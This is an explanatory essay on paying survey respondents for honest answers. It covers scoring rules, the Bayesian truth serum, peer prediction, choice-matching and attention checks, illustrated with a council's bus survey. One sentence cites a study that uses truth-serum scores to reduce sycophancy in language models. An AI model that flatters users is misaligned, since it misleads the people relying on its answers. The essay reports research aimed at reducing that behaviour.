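Students in Pittsburgh learned that a computer would pick either a red or a blue urn, and they also learned the chance that it would be red, for example 80%. They then had to report that chance. Whoever reported *q* won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. If the true chance of red is *p*, the overall chance of winning is

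*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²)

Its slope is 2(*p* − *q*), so it rises until *q* reaches *p* and falls after that. A student who wants the best chance of winning should therefore report the truth, however much or little she likes risk. When the true chance of red is 80%, her options include:

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
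|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The students only had to repeat a number they had just read, and the instructions told them that accuracy gave them the best chance of winning. Yet when they could also see the chance of winning for each possible report, 41.5% of their reports were false. When the correct number was not 50%, more than half were false, and the errors tended toward 50%. Among students who were told the same thing about accuracy but saw no figures, only 21.7% of reports were false, and the errors did not tend toward 50%.

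The table helps to explain the errors. A student who says 70% instead of 80% lowers her chance of the prize by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. This looks like a good trade unless she remembers that red is four times as likely. The error also lowers her overall chance by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. One student explained that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

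Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. False reports fell to 32.5%, still well above the rate among students who saw no figures. A further group learned their chances of winning only after each round, and their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. So the figures themselves seem to have led students to report falsely.

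Such errors can change a study's conclusions. An earlier experiment found that men were more overconfident than women about how they ranked in an arithmetic contest. Danz and colleagues repeated it and found the same difference when participants didn't see the figures, but no difference when they did.

The lesson for survey designers is to tell people truthfully that an accurate answer serves them best, and to give the details to anyone who asks. In the group that saw no figures, only one student in 60 asked for them. This relies on people trusting the designer, so it will work less well for a council that residents suspect of tricks.

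### Selling a one-dollar card

Rules for finding out what people would pay have a similar problem. In *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024) gave 2,575 online participants a card worth a stated amount, either $1 or $3, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it back. A computer then drew a price at random. If the drawn price was at least as high as the participant's price, the participant sold the card at the drawn price. Otherwise, the participant kept the card's value.

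As in the tree-planting vote with a randomly drawn cost, the best answer is the truth, so the best price to ask is the card's value. Someone who asks $2 for a $1 card, for example, loses the chance to sell it for $1.50. If prices range from zero to $4, that mistake costs her about 12 cents on average.

Only 15.5% of the answers were exactly right, and 31% were within 10% of the right amount. Most of the wrong answers were too high, as if people were opening a negotiation. An auction in which participants competed to sell their cards worked better, but still only 20% of the answers were exactly right.

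Real money made no clear difference in either experiment. In the one with random prices, the average error was 55% of the card's value when the payment was imaginary and 51% when it was certain. Groups with a 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance of payment did about as badly.

Drichoutis and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the errors, because they screened out inattentive people, tested the rest on the rule and corrected their mistakes. But a person can pass a test on a rule without seeing what it implies for her own price. If people don't see which answer pays best, raising the payment won't help them find it.

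When studies find no difference between real and hypothetical stakes, both groups may have reported their preferences well, or both may have made the same mistakes. Researchers can distinguish these cases in the card experiment because it has a right answer. Studies of patience and risk have no right answer, so agreement between the groups is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

### When real stakes are worth paying for

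Real stakes are most useful when a respondent can give a generous or agreeable answer without having to act on it. This applies to questions about how much people would pay, donate or share, especially when the amounts are large. A company that can deliver the product it is asking about should sell it to at least some of the respondents.

A company needn't sell the product to every respondent to make the stakes real. Drichoutis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahles and others in which a 10% or even a 1% chance that an answer would count gave about the same values as certainty, and lower values than a purely hypothetical question. If each real transaction costs a company $20, making the stakes real for all 400 respondents costs $8,000, while making them real for a random 1% costs $80. Fitzgerald also favors this approach, as long as researchers tell people honestly how likely their choices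 are to count. A small chance may still be too weak a reason for respondents to study a complicated product closely.

For questions about patience or risk, hypothetical choices are usually good enough to estimate a rough average. When comparing groups or measuring the effect of a change, it is worth giving a random part of the sample real stakes and checking that their answers lead to the same result as the hypothetical ones. Real stakes add little to a simple choice between two timetables when nobody gains by answering falsely. If a payment rule takes a page to explain, the money is better spent on a simpler question.

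The council can't sell a bus route to one household, so its best substitute is a compulsory charge and a survey that residents believe will count. How much it should worry about the remaining bias depends on how close the decision is. Suppose the late bus would cost each household $40 a year. If residents say it is worth $90 to them on average, the council can halve that figure and still approve the bus. If they say $48 and have overstated by 21%, the bus is worth less than it costs, so a binding referendum might be worth its cost.

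## Paying for honest answers that nobody can check

A referendum or a compulsory charge gives the nurse a reason to be truthful because she has to live with the result. Many surveys can't offer either. If the council is only exploring ideas for a bus line it couldn't afford for another ten years, it might offer a bonus for accurate answers instead. But such a bonus normally requires a known truth to check answers against, such as a published unemployment rate, and the council has no independent record of the nurse's view of the late bus.

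The council does have everyone else's answers, though, and for about twenty years researchers have been designing payment rules that compare respondents with one another. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviewed more than 25 of them. Under many of these rules, respondents should in theory earn more by answering honestly, but there is much less evidence that the rules improve real surveys.

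### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule is to pay people when their answers match. The computer scientists von Ahn and Dabbish used it in a 2004 game in which two players saw the same image and scored if they gave it the same label. Lehmann points out that a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should still type "lynx," because her partner probably doesn't know the full name.

The problem is worse with preferences. If the nurse expects 70% of residents to want the frequent bus, ticking it gives her a 70% chance of a match, while ticking the late bus gives her only a 30% chance. So she ticks the frequent bus, and the council learns what residents think is popular.

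Paying people for being close to the group's median has worked better, but that was for forecasts. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, Karger and others recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks. People who expected to earn more by matching the predictions of proven forecasters were more accurate than people with no such incentive. Good forecasters tend to be close to the truth, so trying to match their predictions is a sensible way to be accurate. Preferences have no shared right answer. A nurse who values the late bus at $60 but expects the town's median to be $20 would have to write $20 to maximize her expected payment.

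### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a rule that he called the Bayesian truth serum. Under this rule, the nurse picks a timetable and then predicts what share of respondents will pick each one. Her answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, and her prediction earns more if it is close to the actual shares. Her score for answer *k* is

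ln(*x*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer *k*, and *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) The nurse's own prediction for each answer *j* is *y*ⱼ, and α is a weight that the researcher chooses.

Suppose everyone predicts that 25% of residents will choose the late bus (A) and 75% the frequent bus (B), but 40% choose A and 60% choose B. Each person who chose A scores ln(0.40/0.25) = ln(1.6) ≈ 0.47 points for that answer, and each person who chose B scores ln(0.60/0.75) = ln(0.8) ≈ −0.22. A scores higher, even though fewer people chose it, because more people chose it than predicted.

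The second part of the score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If α is 1, a resident who predicts 25% for the late bus loses 0.05 points here, and would have lost 0.31 by predicting 10%. At that weight, all respondents' points add up to zero, so the council would have to add a fixed payment to avoid charging some of them.

The rule rewards honest answers because people treat their own view as evidence about everyone else's. The nurse wants the late bus herself, so she should expect it to be more popular than her neighbors do.

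For example, suppose residents know that either 60% or 20% of the town wants the late bus, and think both equally likely until they consider their own preference. Someone who wants the late bus should then put the chance of 60% support at three in four, and predict that half the town will choose it. Someone who wants the frequent bus should put that chance at one in three, and predict that a third of the town will choose the late bus. If everyone is honest and makes these predictions, the answers earn:

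| Answer | If 60% want the late bus | If 20% want it | Average expected by someone who wants the late bus | Average expected by someone who wants the frequent bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late bus | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| Frequent bus | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both groups expect to earn more by telling the truth. The rule also slightly rewards thinking. A resident who hasn't thought about her preference does best to tick the frequent bus, and expects to lose 0.05 points. If she works out her preference first, she expects to earn 0.07 points, and a slightly better prediction brings her total gain from thinking to about 0.14 points. If the council pays $1 a point, she gains 14 cents, compared with the 13 cents that forty seconds of the nurse's time are worth.

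Honesty is rewarded only on average. If just 20% of the town wants the late bus, the nurse loses 0.59 points for answering honestly. A low score is therefore no evidence that a particular respondent lied.

### What the truth serum assumes

The argument for honesty depends on several assumptions:

- Respondents start with the same beliefs about what the town might want. The council doesn't need to know what these beliefs are.
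- People with the same preference draw the same conclusion about everyone else, and people with different preferences draw different ones.
- The survey is large. Later versions of the rule also work in small surveys.
- Respondents try to earn as many points as they can on average, and they care about nothing else.

The last assumption is a problem for the council. Lehmann describes these rules as solving a problem in which the respondent doesn't care what happens to her answer, but the nurse wants a bus. Honesty is her best choice only if the bonus she would lose by lying is worth more to her than the influence she would gain. This may not take much money, since in the earlier example with three timetables she gained only about 4 cents by voting for her second choice.

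*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum's score to train language models, cites two cases in which Prelec found that the reward for honesty shrinks toward zero. The first is when people already know how common each answer is. If the local paper has just reported that 40% of residents want the late bus, everyone will predict 40%, and ln(0.40/0.40) is zero. The second is when people give the same answer for different reasons. The nurse wants a late bus for her shifts and a student wants it for parties, so their preferences may lead them to different conclusions about the town.

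Even when all the assumptions hold, telling the truth is only an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) distinguishes this from a stronger property, that telling the truth earns the most whatever other people do. A yes-or-no vote with a compulsory charge has the stronger property, but the truth serum doesn't. Suppose everyone else ticks the timetable they don't want and makes predictions to match. The people who share the nurse's preference now tick the frequent bus, so she earns the most by ticking it too, even though she doesn't want it.

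### Peer prediction and the easy way out

In *peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the researcher uses the nurse's answer to forecast another respondent's and pays her according to how accurate the forecast is. Respondents don't have to predict anything themselves.

With the beliefs in the example above, the council would forecast a 50% chance that another resident ticks the late bus if the nurse ticks it, and a 33% chance if she ticks the frequent bus. Suppose it pays her $1 minus the squared error of this forecast. She believes the right figure is 50%, so she expects 75 cents for an honest answer and 72 cents for a dishonest one.

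*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives two reasons why researchers seldom use such rules. First, the researcher has to know what respondents believe about one another, or the 50% and 33% will be wrong. Researchers can try to estimate these beliefs from the data when people answer many similar questions, as annotators do, but not when a council asks a single question about buses.

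The second reason is that people may earn as much or more without being honest. If every resident ticks the frequent bus without reading the question, the council forecasts a 33% chance of a late-bus tick each time and never sees one, so each resident earns 1 − (1/3)² = 89 cents. Honest residents would have had to think, and would have earned an average of only 75 or 78 cents, depending on their preference. Nobody would earn more by being the only honest person, because the nurse would get just 75 cents for ticking the late bus.

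Residents can reach one of these alternative equilibria without conspiring. If the frequent bus comes first on the form, each may tick the first box because they guess that the others will. People have not always told the truth in laboratory experiments with peer prediction, and these equilibria may be part of the reason.

### Choice-matching

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, designed a rule that should be easier to explain. The nurse again picks a timetable and predicts the shares. Part of her bonus depends on how good her own prediction is, and the rest depends on the predictions of other people who picked the same timetable:

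bonus = λ × *S* + (1 − λ) × *S̄*

*S* is the score of her own prediction, *S̄* is the average score of the people who gave the same answer, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. She gets no bonus unless each timetable is picked by at least one other resident, so residents gain nothing by all ticking the same box.

The nurse thinks 50% is the best prediction for the late bus, and she expects other people who want it to agree. She expects people who want the frequent bus to predict 33%. If she ticks the frequent bus, part of her bonus will depend on predictions she thinks are worse than her own. But the loss may be tiny, since lying costs her an average of 1.4 cents if each prediction earns $1 minus its squared error and λ is one half.

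People with the same preference don't have to make identical predictions, as long as they expect their predictions to be closer to one another's than to those of people with other preferences. The rule can fail when one group is better informed. In a survey about occupations, for example, people might pretend to be labor economists, who probably know best how many people do each job.

The second task can also be a choice between products instead of a prediction. Cvitanić and colleagues suggest a product lottery, in which some winners get the product they chose and others get the one chosen by someone who gave the same survey answer. The council could let respondents choose between a $20 voucher for night taxis and $20 of daytime bus tickets, and draw ten winners. Half would get what they chose, and the other half would get what a randomly picked person with the same timetable answer chose.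 The nurse wants the taxi voucher and expects other supporters of the late bus to want it too, so if she ticks the frequent bus, she may end up with tickets that are worth only $5 to her.

With 400 respondents, she has a 1 in 80 chance of receiving someone else's choice. If all late-bus supporters choose the taxi voucher and everyone else chooses the tickets, lying costs her 19 cents on average. If 70% of late-bus supporters and 30% of the others choose the voucher, it costs her 7.5 cents. If both groups choose the voucher at the same rate, it costs her nothing. So the incentive depends on how strongly the two answers are correlated, and on whether respondents realize that they are.

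### Solar panels and forests in Warsaw

Between January and March 2021, Zawojska and Krawczyk tried choice-matching on Warsaw taxpayers aged up to forty, recruited from a university's volunteer panel. Each participant first split 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. The researchers would carry out the split for three participants chosen at random.

Participants then read about a plan for solar panels in the city's stations and parks. They wrote down the most extra tax they would pay for it each year for five years. The plan was hypothetical, so nobody would have to pay the tax.

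For a random half of the participants, this was an ordinary survey question. The others learned that the researchers would draw three more people and give each of them 1,000 zloty to split. For these three, the forest's share would be the average amount given by respondents who had named a similar sum for the solar panels. The instructions explained why exaggerating could backfire. Someone who cares little about the environment, but names a high sum to look good, will be grouped with generous respondents and may give the forest more than she wanted to. They also gave an example of how naming too little could backfire.

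The researchers dropped the six fastest of the 201 responses and analyzed the other 195:

| | Ordinary survey | Choice-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to pay per year | 198 zloty | 300 zloty |
| Median | 100 zloty | 120 zloty |
| Middle half of answers | 20–200 zloty | 60–400 zloty |
| "Definitely" understood the instructions | 81% | 58% |
| Median time for the survey | 6.0 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
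| Rank correlation between solar and forest amounts | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Answers were significantly higher under choice-matching (*p* = 0.006 on a rank-based test), but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The medians are only 20 zloty apart, so most of the gap in the means comes from people who named large sums. The estimated average difference is 84 zloty, with a margin of error of about 83, in a statistical model that assumes answers of zero may stand for negative values.

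Participants also probably had little reason to be honest. Over the whole sample, the correlation between the solar and forest amounts was 0.145, so one ranking accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. Joining the wrong group would therefore have changed the forest's share very little on average. The chance of being one of the three people was only about 3%, so even a false answer that moved the forest's share by 100 zloty would have cost the participant at most 3 zloty on average, less than a euro.

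Participants' beliefs about the correlation matter more than its actual size. Zawojska and Krawczyk later described the study to 166 other people from the same panel and offered prizes for guessing how the two amounts were related. About half guessed correctly that people who gave more to the forest also named higher amounts for the solar panels. More than a quarter guessed the reverse, and the rest expected no relationship. If the original participants had similar beliefs, about half of them lacked the incentive the researchers intended.

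### Why a higher figure need not be a truer one

Nobody knows what the solar panels were worth to these people, so choice-matching may have either corrected answers that were too low or pushed answers too high.

Zawojska and Krawczyk favor the first explanation. People answering an open-ended question often have a reason to name too low an amount, and Vossler and Holladay also got higher answers when they gave people an incentive to be truthful. But surveys without real payment usually produce answers that are too high, a problem known as hypothetical bias. If choice-matching had lowered the average by 100 zloty, Zawojska and Krawczyk could have argued just as plausibly that it had removed this bias.

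The order of the questions may have let choice-matching inflate the answers. Before participants read about the solar panels, they had already given an average of about two thirds of the 1,000 zloty to the forest. Someone who gave 900 zloty might think solar panels are a waste of money but expect solar enthusiasts to be generous to forests. She could then protect her 900 zloty by naming a large sum for the panels, because the rule rewards her for naming whatever sum will put her among people who split the money as she did, even if it isn't her true one. If many people reasoned this way, choice-matching would raise both the average and the correlation, and both were higher in the choice-matching group.

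The longer instructions may also have made people think more about the environment. Zawojska and Krawczyk doubt this, because both groups rated the solar program equally important. But a broad rating of importance could easily miss a change in how much people would pay.

They suggest a better test, in which the researcher assigns each participant a value for the good, as Drichoutis and colleagues did by giving people a card worth a stated amount. The researcher could then see whether choice-matching brings answers closer to those values.

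### How the truth serum has done in surveys

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, an early test of the truth serum, Weaver and Prelec (2013) mostly asked people which items on a list they recognized. According to Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec confirmed that the serum can reduce deliberate deception and carelessness. But they also warned that even large rewards may not correct distortions that people aren't aware of.

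Two later studies were registered reports, in which researchers fix their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*) tried to repeat an earlier study in which the truth serum had changed people's answers to philosophical questions, such as whether torture can be morally permissible. They planned for 700 British participants and compared the truth serum with ordinary payment, with a larger payment and with the prediction task alone. Answers under the truth serum did not differ significantly from those under ordinary payment. They also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes a person's own. This would be a drawback for the council, which wants to know what the nurse prefers before she thinks about what the town prefers.

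In the second study, *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), 877 participants rated ten uncomfortable statements, for example that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. The researchers expected people to hide their agreement in an ordinary survey and admit more of it under the truth serum. They also paid one group its first bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real.

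Agreement fell instead. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more agreement, the average was 25.0 with ordinary payment, 23.1 with the truth serum and 22.9 with the truth serum and the early bonus. The truth serum may have backfired by making people try harder to look good, since they knew that researchers were scoring their answers. Or it may have worked by making people think more carefully and reject statements that they would otherwise have agreed with out of habit. As in Warsaw, the researchers could tell that the answers had changed but not whether they had become more accurate.

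Lee had a better standard of comparison, because some of the participants in his experiments made real choices. In one experiment, people decided whether to give $5 to children with cancer or keep it. In another, they decided whether to stay off Facebook for a week in return for various sums. Lee compared these real choices with hypothetical answers under four conditions:

| Group | Chose to donate the $5 | Median price for a week without Facebook |
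|---|---|---|
| Real choice | 29.7% | $15.61 |
| Hypothetical question | 61.3% | $4.94 |
| Truth serum | 45.3% | $5.03 |
| Warning about hypothetical bias | 47.9% | $10.64 |
| Truth serum and warning | 29.5% | $11.58 |

The truth serum alone removed about half of the exaggeration in the donation question but had no effect on the Facebook question. When it was combined with a warning, people's answers matched the real donations almost exactly and came much closer to the real Facebook price. Lee suspected that people in the real group wanted extra money because the researchers would monitor their accounts. When another group given the truth serum and the warning imagined the same monitoring, its median price was $15.00.

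These are the most promising results for the truth serum in valuation surveys, but both corrections go in the same direction. People kept more of the $5 and demanded more to give up Facebook, so the combination may just make people more hard-headed about money. This helps when the original answers are too generous or too agreeable, but it might do harm on an open-ended question about taxes, where people often already name too low an amount.

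Lehmann finds the evidence for these rules sparse and weak, and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed ways of finding out what people believe and similarly concluded that complex methods do not systematically outperform simply asking.

### Whether respondents need to understand the rule

Lehmann blames complexity for much of this. If respondents don't see how their answers affect their pay, the payment rule can't influence them. Few people could work out the truth serum's formula while filling in a form.

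Researchers often don't explain to respondents how their answers are scored. Neville and Williams told participants that research by MIT scientists, published in the journal *Science*, had led to "an algorithm for detecting truth-telling," and that the top-scoring half would earn a bonus. Some researchers call this the intimidation method. As Cvitanić and colleagues note, it can change the answers, but nobody knows how many respondents believe the claim.

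If respondents change their answers because they believe the claim that honesty pays, the formula itself isn't influencing them. Neville and Williams mention an apparent success of the truth serum that may illustrate this. Frank and others tested it on online reports of coin flips and dice rolls, where both researchers and respondents know how often each result should come up. If everyone reports honestly and predicts that half of the coins will land heads, both answers score ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the formula doesn't reward telling the truth over lying. Any improvement in honesty probably came from being told that honesty pays, or from feeling that someone was checking.

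Making the claim without using the formula would be a lie, and people who take surveys regularly would eventually notice that honest answers earn no more than careless ones. Even with the formula, Neville and Williams's wording is too strong, because a truth serum score can't show whether an individual told the truth. "On average, you will earn more by answering truthfully" is closer to what the theory supports, but it holds only if other people are honest too.

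Explaining everything also has risks. In the experiments of Danz and colleagues, students gave more false reports when they could see how their pay depended on their answers. The Warsaw researchers explained choice-matching with two clear examples, but the share of people who said they had definitely understood the instructions still fell from 81% to 58%. People were judging their own understanding, and a quiz might have shown a larger gap.

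The council should leave these rules out of its bus survey and simply ask for honest answers, because there is no good evidence that the rules would improve the answers. If the extra instructions took as long as they did in Warsaw, they would take up about 52 cents' worth of the nurse's time, or $209 worth across 400 respondents if everyone's time is valued at the same hourly rate.

A researcher testing whether choice-matching works should first check that people expect the two answers to go together, as Zawojska and Krawczyk advise. It would also help to give another group the same request for honesty and the same chance of a bonus, but with winners drawn purely by lot. If both groups answer alike, the matching rule adds nothing to the effect of the request and the bonus.

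## Checking whether the answers reflect real preferences

No incentive works on everyone, so the council needs to judge how far to trust its 400 replies. It can look for signs that the nurse didn't read the question or would answer differently if she saw it again.

### Four common checks

An *instructed-response item* is an instruction to tick a particular box. The council might write "Please select 'disagree' on this line" halfway down a list of statements about buses. Anyone who ticks something else probably wasn't reading. But a person who ticks one of five boxes at random passes one time in five, and a person who ticks "disagree" on every line always passes.

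Online forms can record response times automatically, and these are most useful for identifying answers given too quickly to reflect a real preference. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, gave people a limited time to choose between two imaginary political candidates, then asked them the same question again later. With two seconds per question, about half gave a different answer the second time, as would be expected if they had answered at random. With six seconds, 26% did. A slow answer is less informative, because the respondent may have been doing something else. Jenke and King recommend timing a few warm-up questions instead of the important one, because how long people take to answer the important question may depend on what they prefer.

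Identical answers down a list, known as straight-lining, are harder to interpret. They can be a shortcut, but *Valid vs. Invalid straightlining* points out that they can also be accurate, and that better questions can produce more of them. A nurse who badly wants a late bus should tick "strongly agree" next to five well-written statements in favor of one. Including a reversed statement, such as "The last bus already runs late enough," helps distinguish the two cases. If she strongly agrees with that too, she probably isn't reading the statements.

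The fourth check is to ask the same question twice. If the council swaps the order of the timetables the second time, a person who always ticks the first box will contradict himself.

None of these checks detects respondents who lie carefully. A nurse who falsely ticks "strongly" to gain influence will read every line, take her time and give the same answer if asked again.

### How many people are careless

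*More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) reports that estimates of the share of careless respondents range from 3% to 46%, with 8% to 12% typical. In the paper's own survey of 1,112 Turkish students, 11.3% failed an item with the instruction to choose "neutral." If careless students ticked one of the five boxes at random, a fifth of them passed by luck, and the true share was about 14%. It was higher if many of them ticked "neutral" on every item, because they would have passed too.

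Shamon and Berning (2020), in *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys*, show how much the result depends on the check. In 2014 they gave the same four checks to about 200 members of a German commercial panel, who earned €1 each, and about 200 unpaid volunteers from a scientific panel. These are the shares who failed:

| Check | Paid panel | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions above a list of jobs say to enter "0" for one of them | 69% | 55% |
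| Statement in a list: "I was born before 1920" | 7% | 0% |
| Line in a list asks people to mark "applies completely" | 8% | 0.5% |
| Instructions for the last of ten similar tasks say to tick a certain box | 80% | 68% |

Most of the variation in failure rates comes from where the check appears. People skip instructions when they think they already know what to do, especially on the tenth task of the same kind. That is a reasonable way to read a form, so answers from people who fail the check can still be useful, even when the failure rate is 80%. But the council shouldn't put anything important in the instructions.

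The volunteers failed less often than the paid panel, perhaps because they took part out of interest. But 59% of the volunteers were in the highest education group, compared with 20% of the paid panel, so payment may not explain the difference.

Checks that look alike can give very different results. Jenke and King tried six common ones, and pass rates ranged from about 30% to nearly 100%. When people took the same check at the start and end of a survey, their results changed about as often as answers to ordinary questions do. A single failure may show only that someone's attention lapsed for a moment.

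### Whether checks annoy people

Some researchers worry that checks insult respondents, while others hope they show that somebody cares about the answers. Shamon and Berning tested this by leaving the checks out for a random part of each sample. Among the volunteers, 24.5% quit partway through the survey without checks, compared with 16.0% with them. The checks reduced quitting most among people who had little interest in the topic. In the paid panel, they did not significantly change how many people quit, possibly because quitters lost their one-euro payment. Shamon and Berning conclude that checks motivate people more than they put them off.

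Jenke and King are warier, arguing that trick questions turn a cooperative conversation into a contest in which people look for the next trap and read everything else less carefully. In their own experiment, though, adding checks had no measurable effect on how often people changed their answers. The volunteers in Germany also saw a short explanation, such as "to show that you have read this sentence." A single plainly worded check that gives a reason is unlikely to do harm.

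### When carelessness looks like reliability

Researchers who ask several questions about one subject often report *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how closely the answers go together. A value near 1 usually counts as a sign of a reliable survey. With *k* questions, an average variance of *v* and an average covariance between questions of *c*, it is

α = *kc* / [(*k* − 1)*c* + *v*]

Carden, Camper and Holtzman (2018), in *Cronbach's Alpha under Insufficient Effort Responding*, worked out how careless answers affect alpha. In one of their examples, attentive people answer five questions with *v* = 2 and *c* = 0.235, so alpha is a poor 0.40. If a fifth of the respondents instead tick the same box for every question, and their choices of box are spread evenly over the scale, their answers are perfectly correlated across questions. This raises *c* to 0.588 and alpha to 0.68, so the careless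 answers make the survey look much better. If that fifth had ticked boxes at random, alpha would have fallen to 0.34.

Carden and colleagues also conclude that alpha falls with a mixture of 20% random answers and 5% straight-lining, but they misplace a decimal point (0.2 × 2 is 0.4, not 0.04). With the correct figure, alpha rises to 0.44, so a few straight-liners can raise alpha even when four times as many people answer at random.

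Random answers can also raise alpha if they have a different average from the careful ones. In a simulated example, six attentive people gave answers around 2 and four careless people gave answers around 4. Alpha was close to zero within each group, but 0.87 for all ten people together. Such a difference in averages can also create false relationships between questions. *Careless Responding* reanalyzed data from three high-profile articles and found that many of their effects would have been too large if the researchers hadn't screened out careless participants.

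Reversed statements partly solve the problem, because respondents who give the same answer to every statement then contradict themselves, which lowers alpha. When Ertuna and colleagues removed the students who failed their check, reliability improved mainly on the two parts of the questionnaire that contained reversed statements.

### The same question, moments later

Jenke and King ran 59 surveys over three years, and in 53 of them they measured how often people changed their answer when asked an identical question again, a few similar questions later. Most of the repeated questions were *conjoint* questions, which ask people to choose between two options that differ in several ways at once, such as candidates with different parties, ages and education. On average, 23.0% of people gave a different answer the second time. The figure was probably similar in 1948, when voters in Elmira, New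 York, reported their choice twice, a month apart, and between 11% and 33% changed it.

People don't seem to notice when a question is repeated. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with 9,472 respondents, and none mentioned having seen a question before.

Better wording made little difference to how often respondents changed their answers. Jenke and King compared four questions from a national election survey with improved versions that, for example, added missing labels or split a question that asked two things at once. With the improved versions, respondents changed their answers slightly more often on two questions and slightly less often on the other two, but none of the differences was significant.

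Stricter screening didn't help much either. About 22% of people who spent at least ten seconds on the question still changed their answer, as did 21% of those who said they had nothing else on their minds when they began. Clayton and colleagues dropped everyone who had failed an attention check, and an average of 23% of the rest still changed their answers.

Asking an easier question does help. In Jenke and King's surveys, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their position on a wordy seven-point scale about environmental regulation. That comparison is a little unfair, since moving from 4 to 5 counts as a change. Clayton and colleagues asked people three ordinary political questions twice, a week apart, and between 3% and 13% of the answers changed, compared with about 20% for choices between candidates. The 23% change rate therefore applies to fairly complicated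 choices, and the rate for the council's simpler question about two timetables should be lower.

### Why people change their answers

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse proposed that many people have no real opinion on public issues and answer more or less at random. Jenke and King doubt that this explains most changes in answers, because decades of surveys have found stable patterns that random answers couldn't produce. People who choose between two boxes at random change their answer half the time, so with a 23% change rate, at most 46% of respondents could have had no preference, and the share would be that high only if everyone else always gave the same answer.

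Another explanation is that the measure is faulty. The nurse might read an ambiguous question differently the second time. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed a related idea, that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever one is on their minds. An earlier question about taxis might remind the nurse of her expensive nights, and a later one about winter might remind her of the cold waits. Jenke and King tested this by putting the same prompt before the question both times, so that people would have the same thing in mind. They tried five prompts, and people changed their answers about as often as before.

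They favor a third explanation, that some randomness is part of how people decide. In one experiment they told people that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them, and asked them to vote for four offices. The best strategy is to choose A every time, but 45% didn't. Over eight versions of the experiment, an average of 50.5% didn't. One such habit is what psychologists call *probability matching*, choosing an option as often as you expect it to be the better one. A nurse who does this and is 70% sure that the late bus would suit her better chooses it 70% of the time, so she answers two identical questions differently 42% of the time.

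This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may have split their votes as a hedge or taken "three in four" as a hint to choose A for three of the four offices. Neither would explain why someone changes her mind about buses. Jenke and King also found that about 20% of people changed their answers even when the two candidates differed on all six listed characteristics. They take this as a sign that indifference isn't the main cause, but two candidates can differ in every respect and still appeal to someone equally.

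All three explanations probably account for some of the changes. Random error and near-indifference seem the most likely causes when attentive people answer clear questions, and neither means that a respondent was careless.

### From changed answers to wrong answers

Clayton and colleagues give a formula for working out how many answers are wrong. Let τ be the chance that an answer doesn't match the respondent's preference. Her two answers differ if exactly one of them is wrong, so the change rate is

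*D* = 2τ(1 − τ)

which gives

τ = [1 − √(1 − 2*D*)] / 2

With *D* = 0.23, τ is 0.133, so about 13% of answers are wrong. The error rate is slightly more than half of 23% because people who answer wrongly both times look consistent.

Suppose that 60% of residents really prefer the late bus. Of these, 87% say so, and 13% of the others tick the late bus by mistake. Measured support is

0.60 × 0.867 + 0.40 × 0.133 = 0.573

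or about 57%. To recover the true figure, the council subtracts τ from the measured share and divides by 1 − 2τ. Differences between groups shrink as well. If support is 30 points higher among night workers than among other residents, the survey will show a gap of about 22 points. With a simpler question and a change rate of 13%, about 7% of answers would be wrong, and 60% support would show up as 59%.

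The calculation depends on three assumptions, and each can fail:

- **Everyone is equally likely to make an error.** Suppose instead that 46% of people toss a coin and the rest never make a mistake. The change rate is still 23%, but now 23% of answers are wrong, and 60% support shows up as 55%.
- **Errors are equally likely in both directions.** Suppose that only supporters of the late bus make mistakes, perhaps because the frequent bus sounds more public-spirited, and that each of their answers has a 26% chance of being wrong. The change rate is again 23%, but support shows up as 44%, and the late bus loses. The correction would lower it further, to about 42%.
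- **The two errors are independent.** People who misread the question the same way twice, remember their first answer or lie consistently don't change their answers, so the change rate misses their errors.

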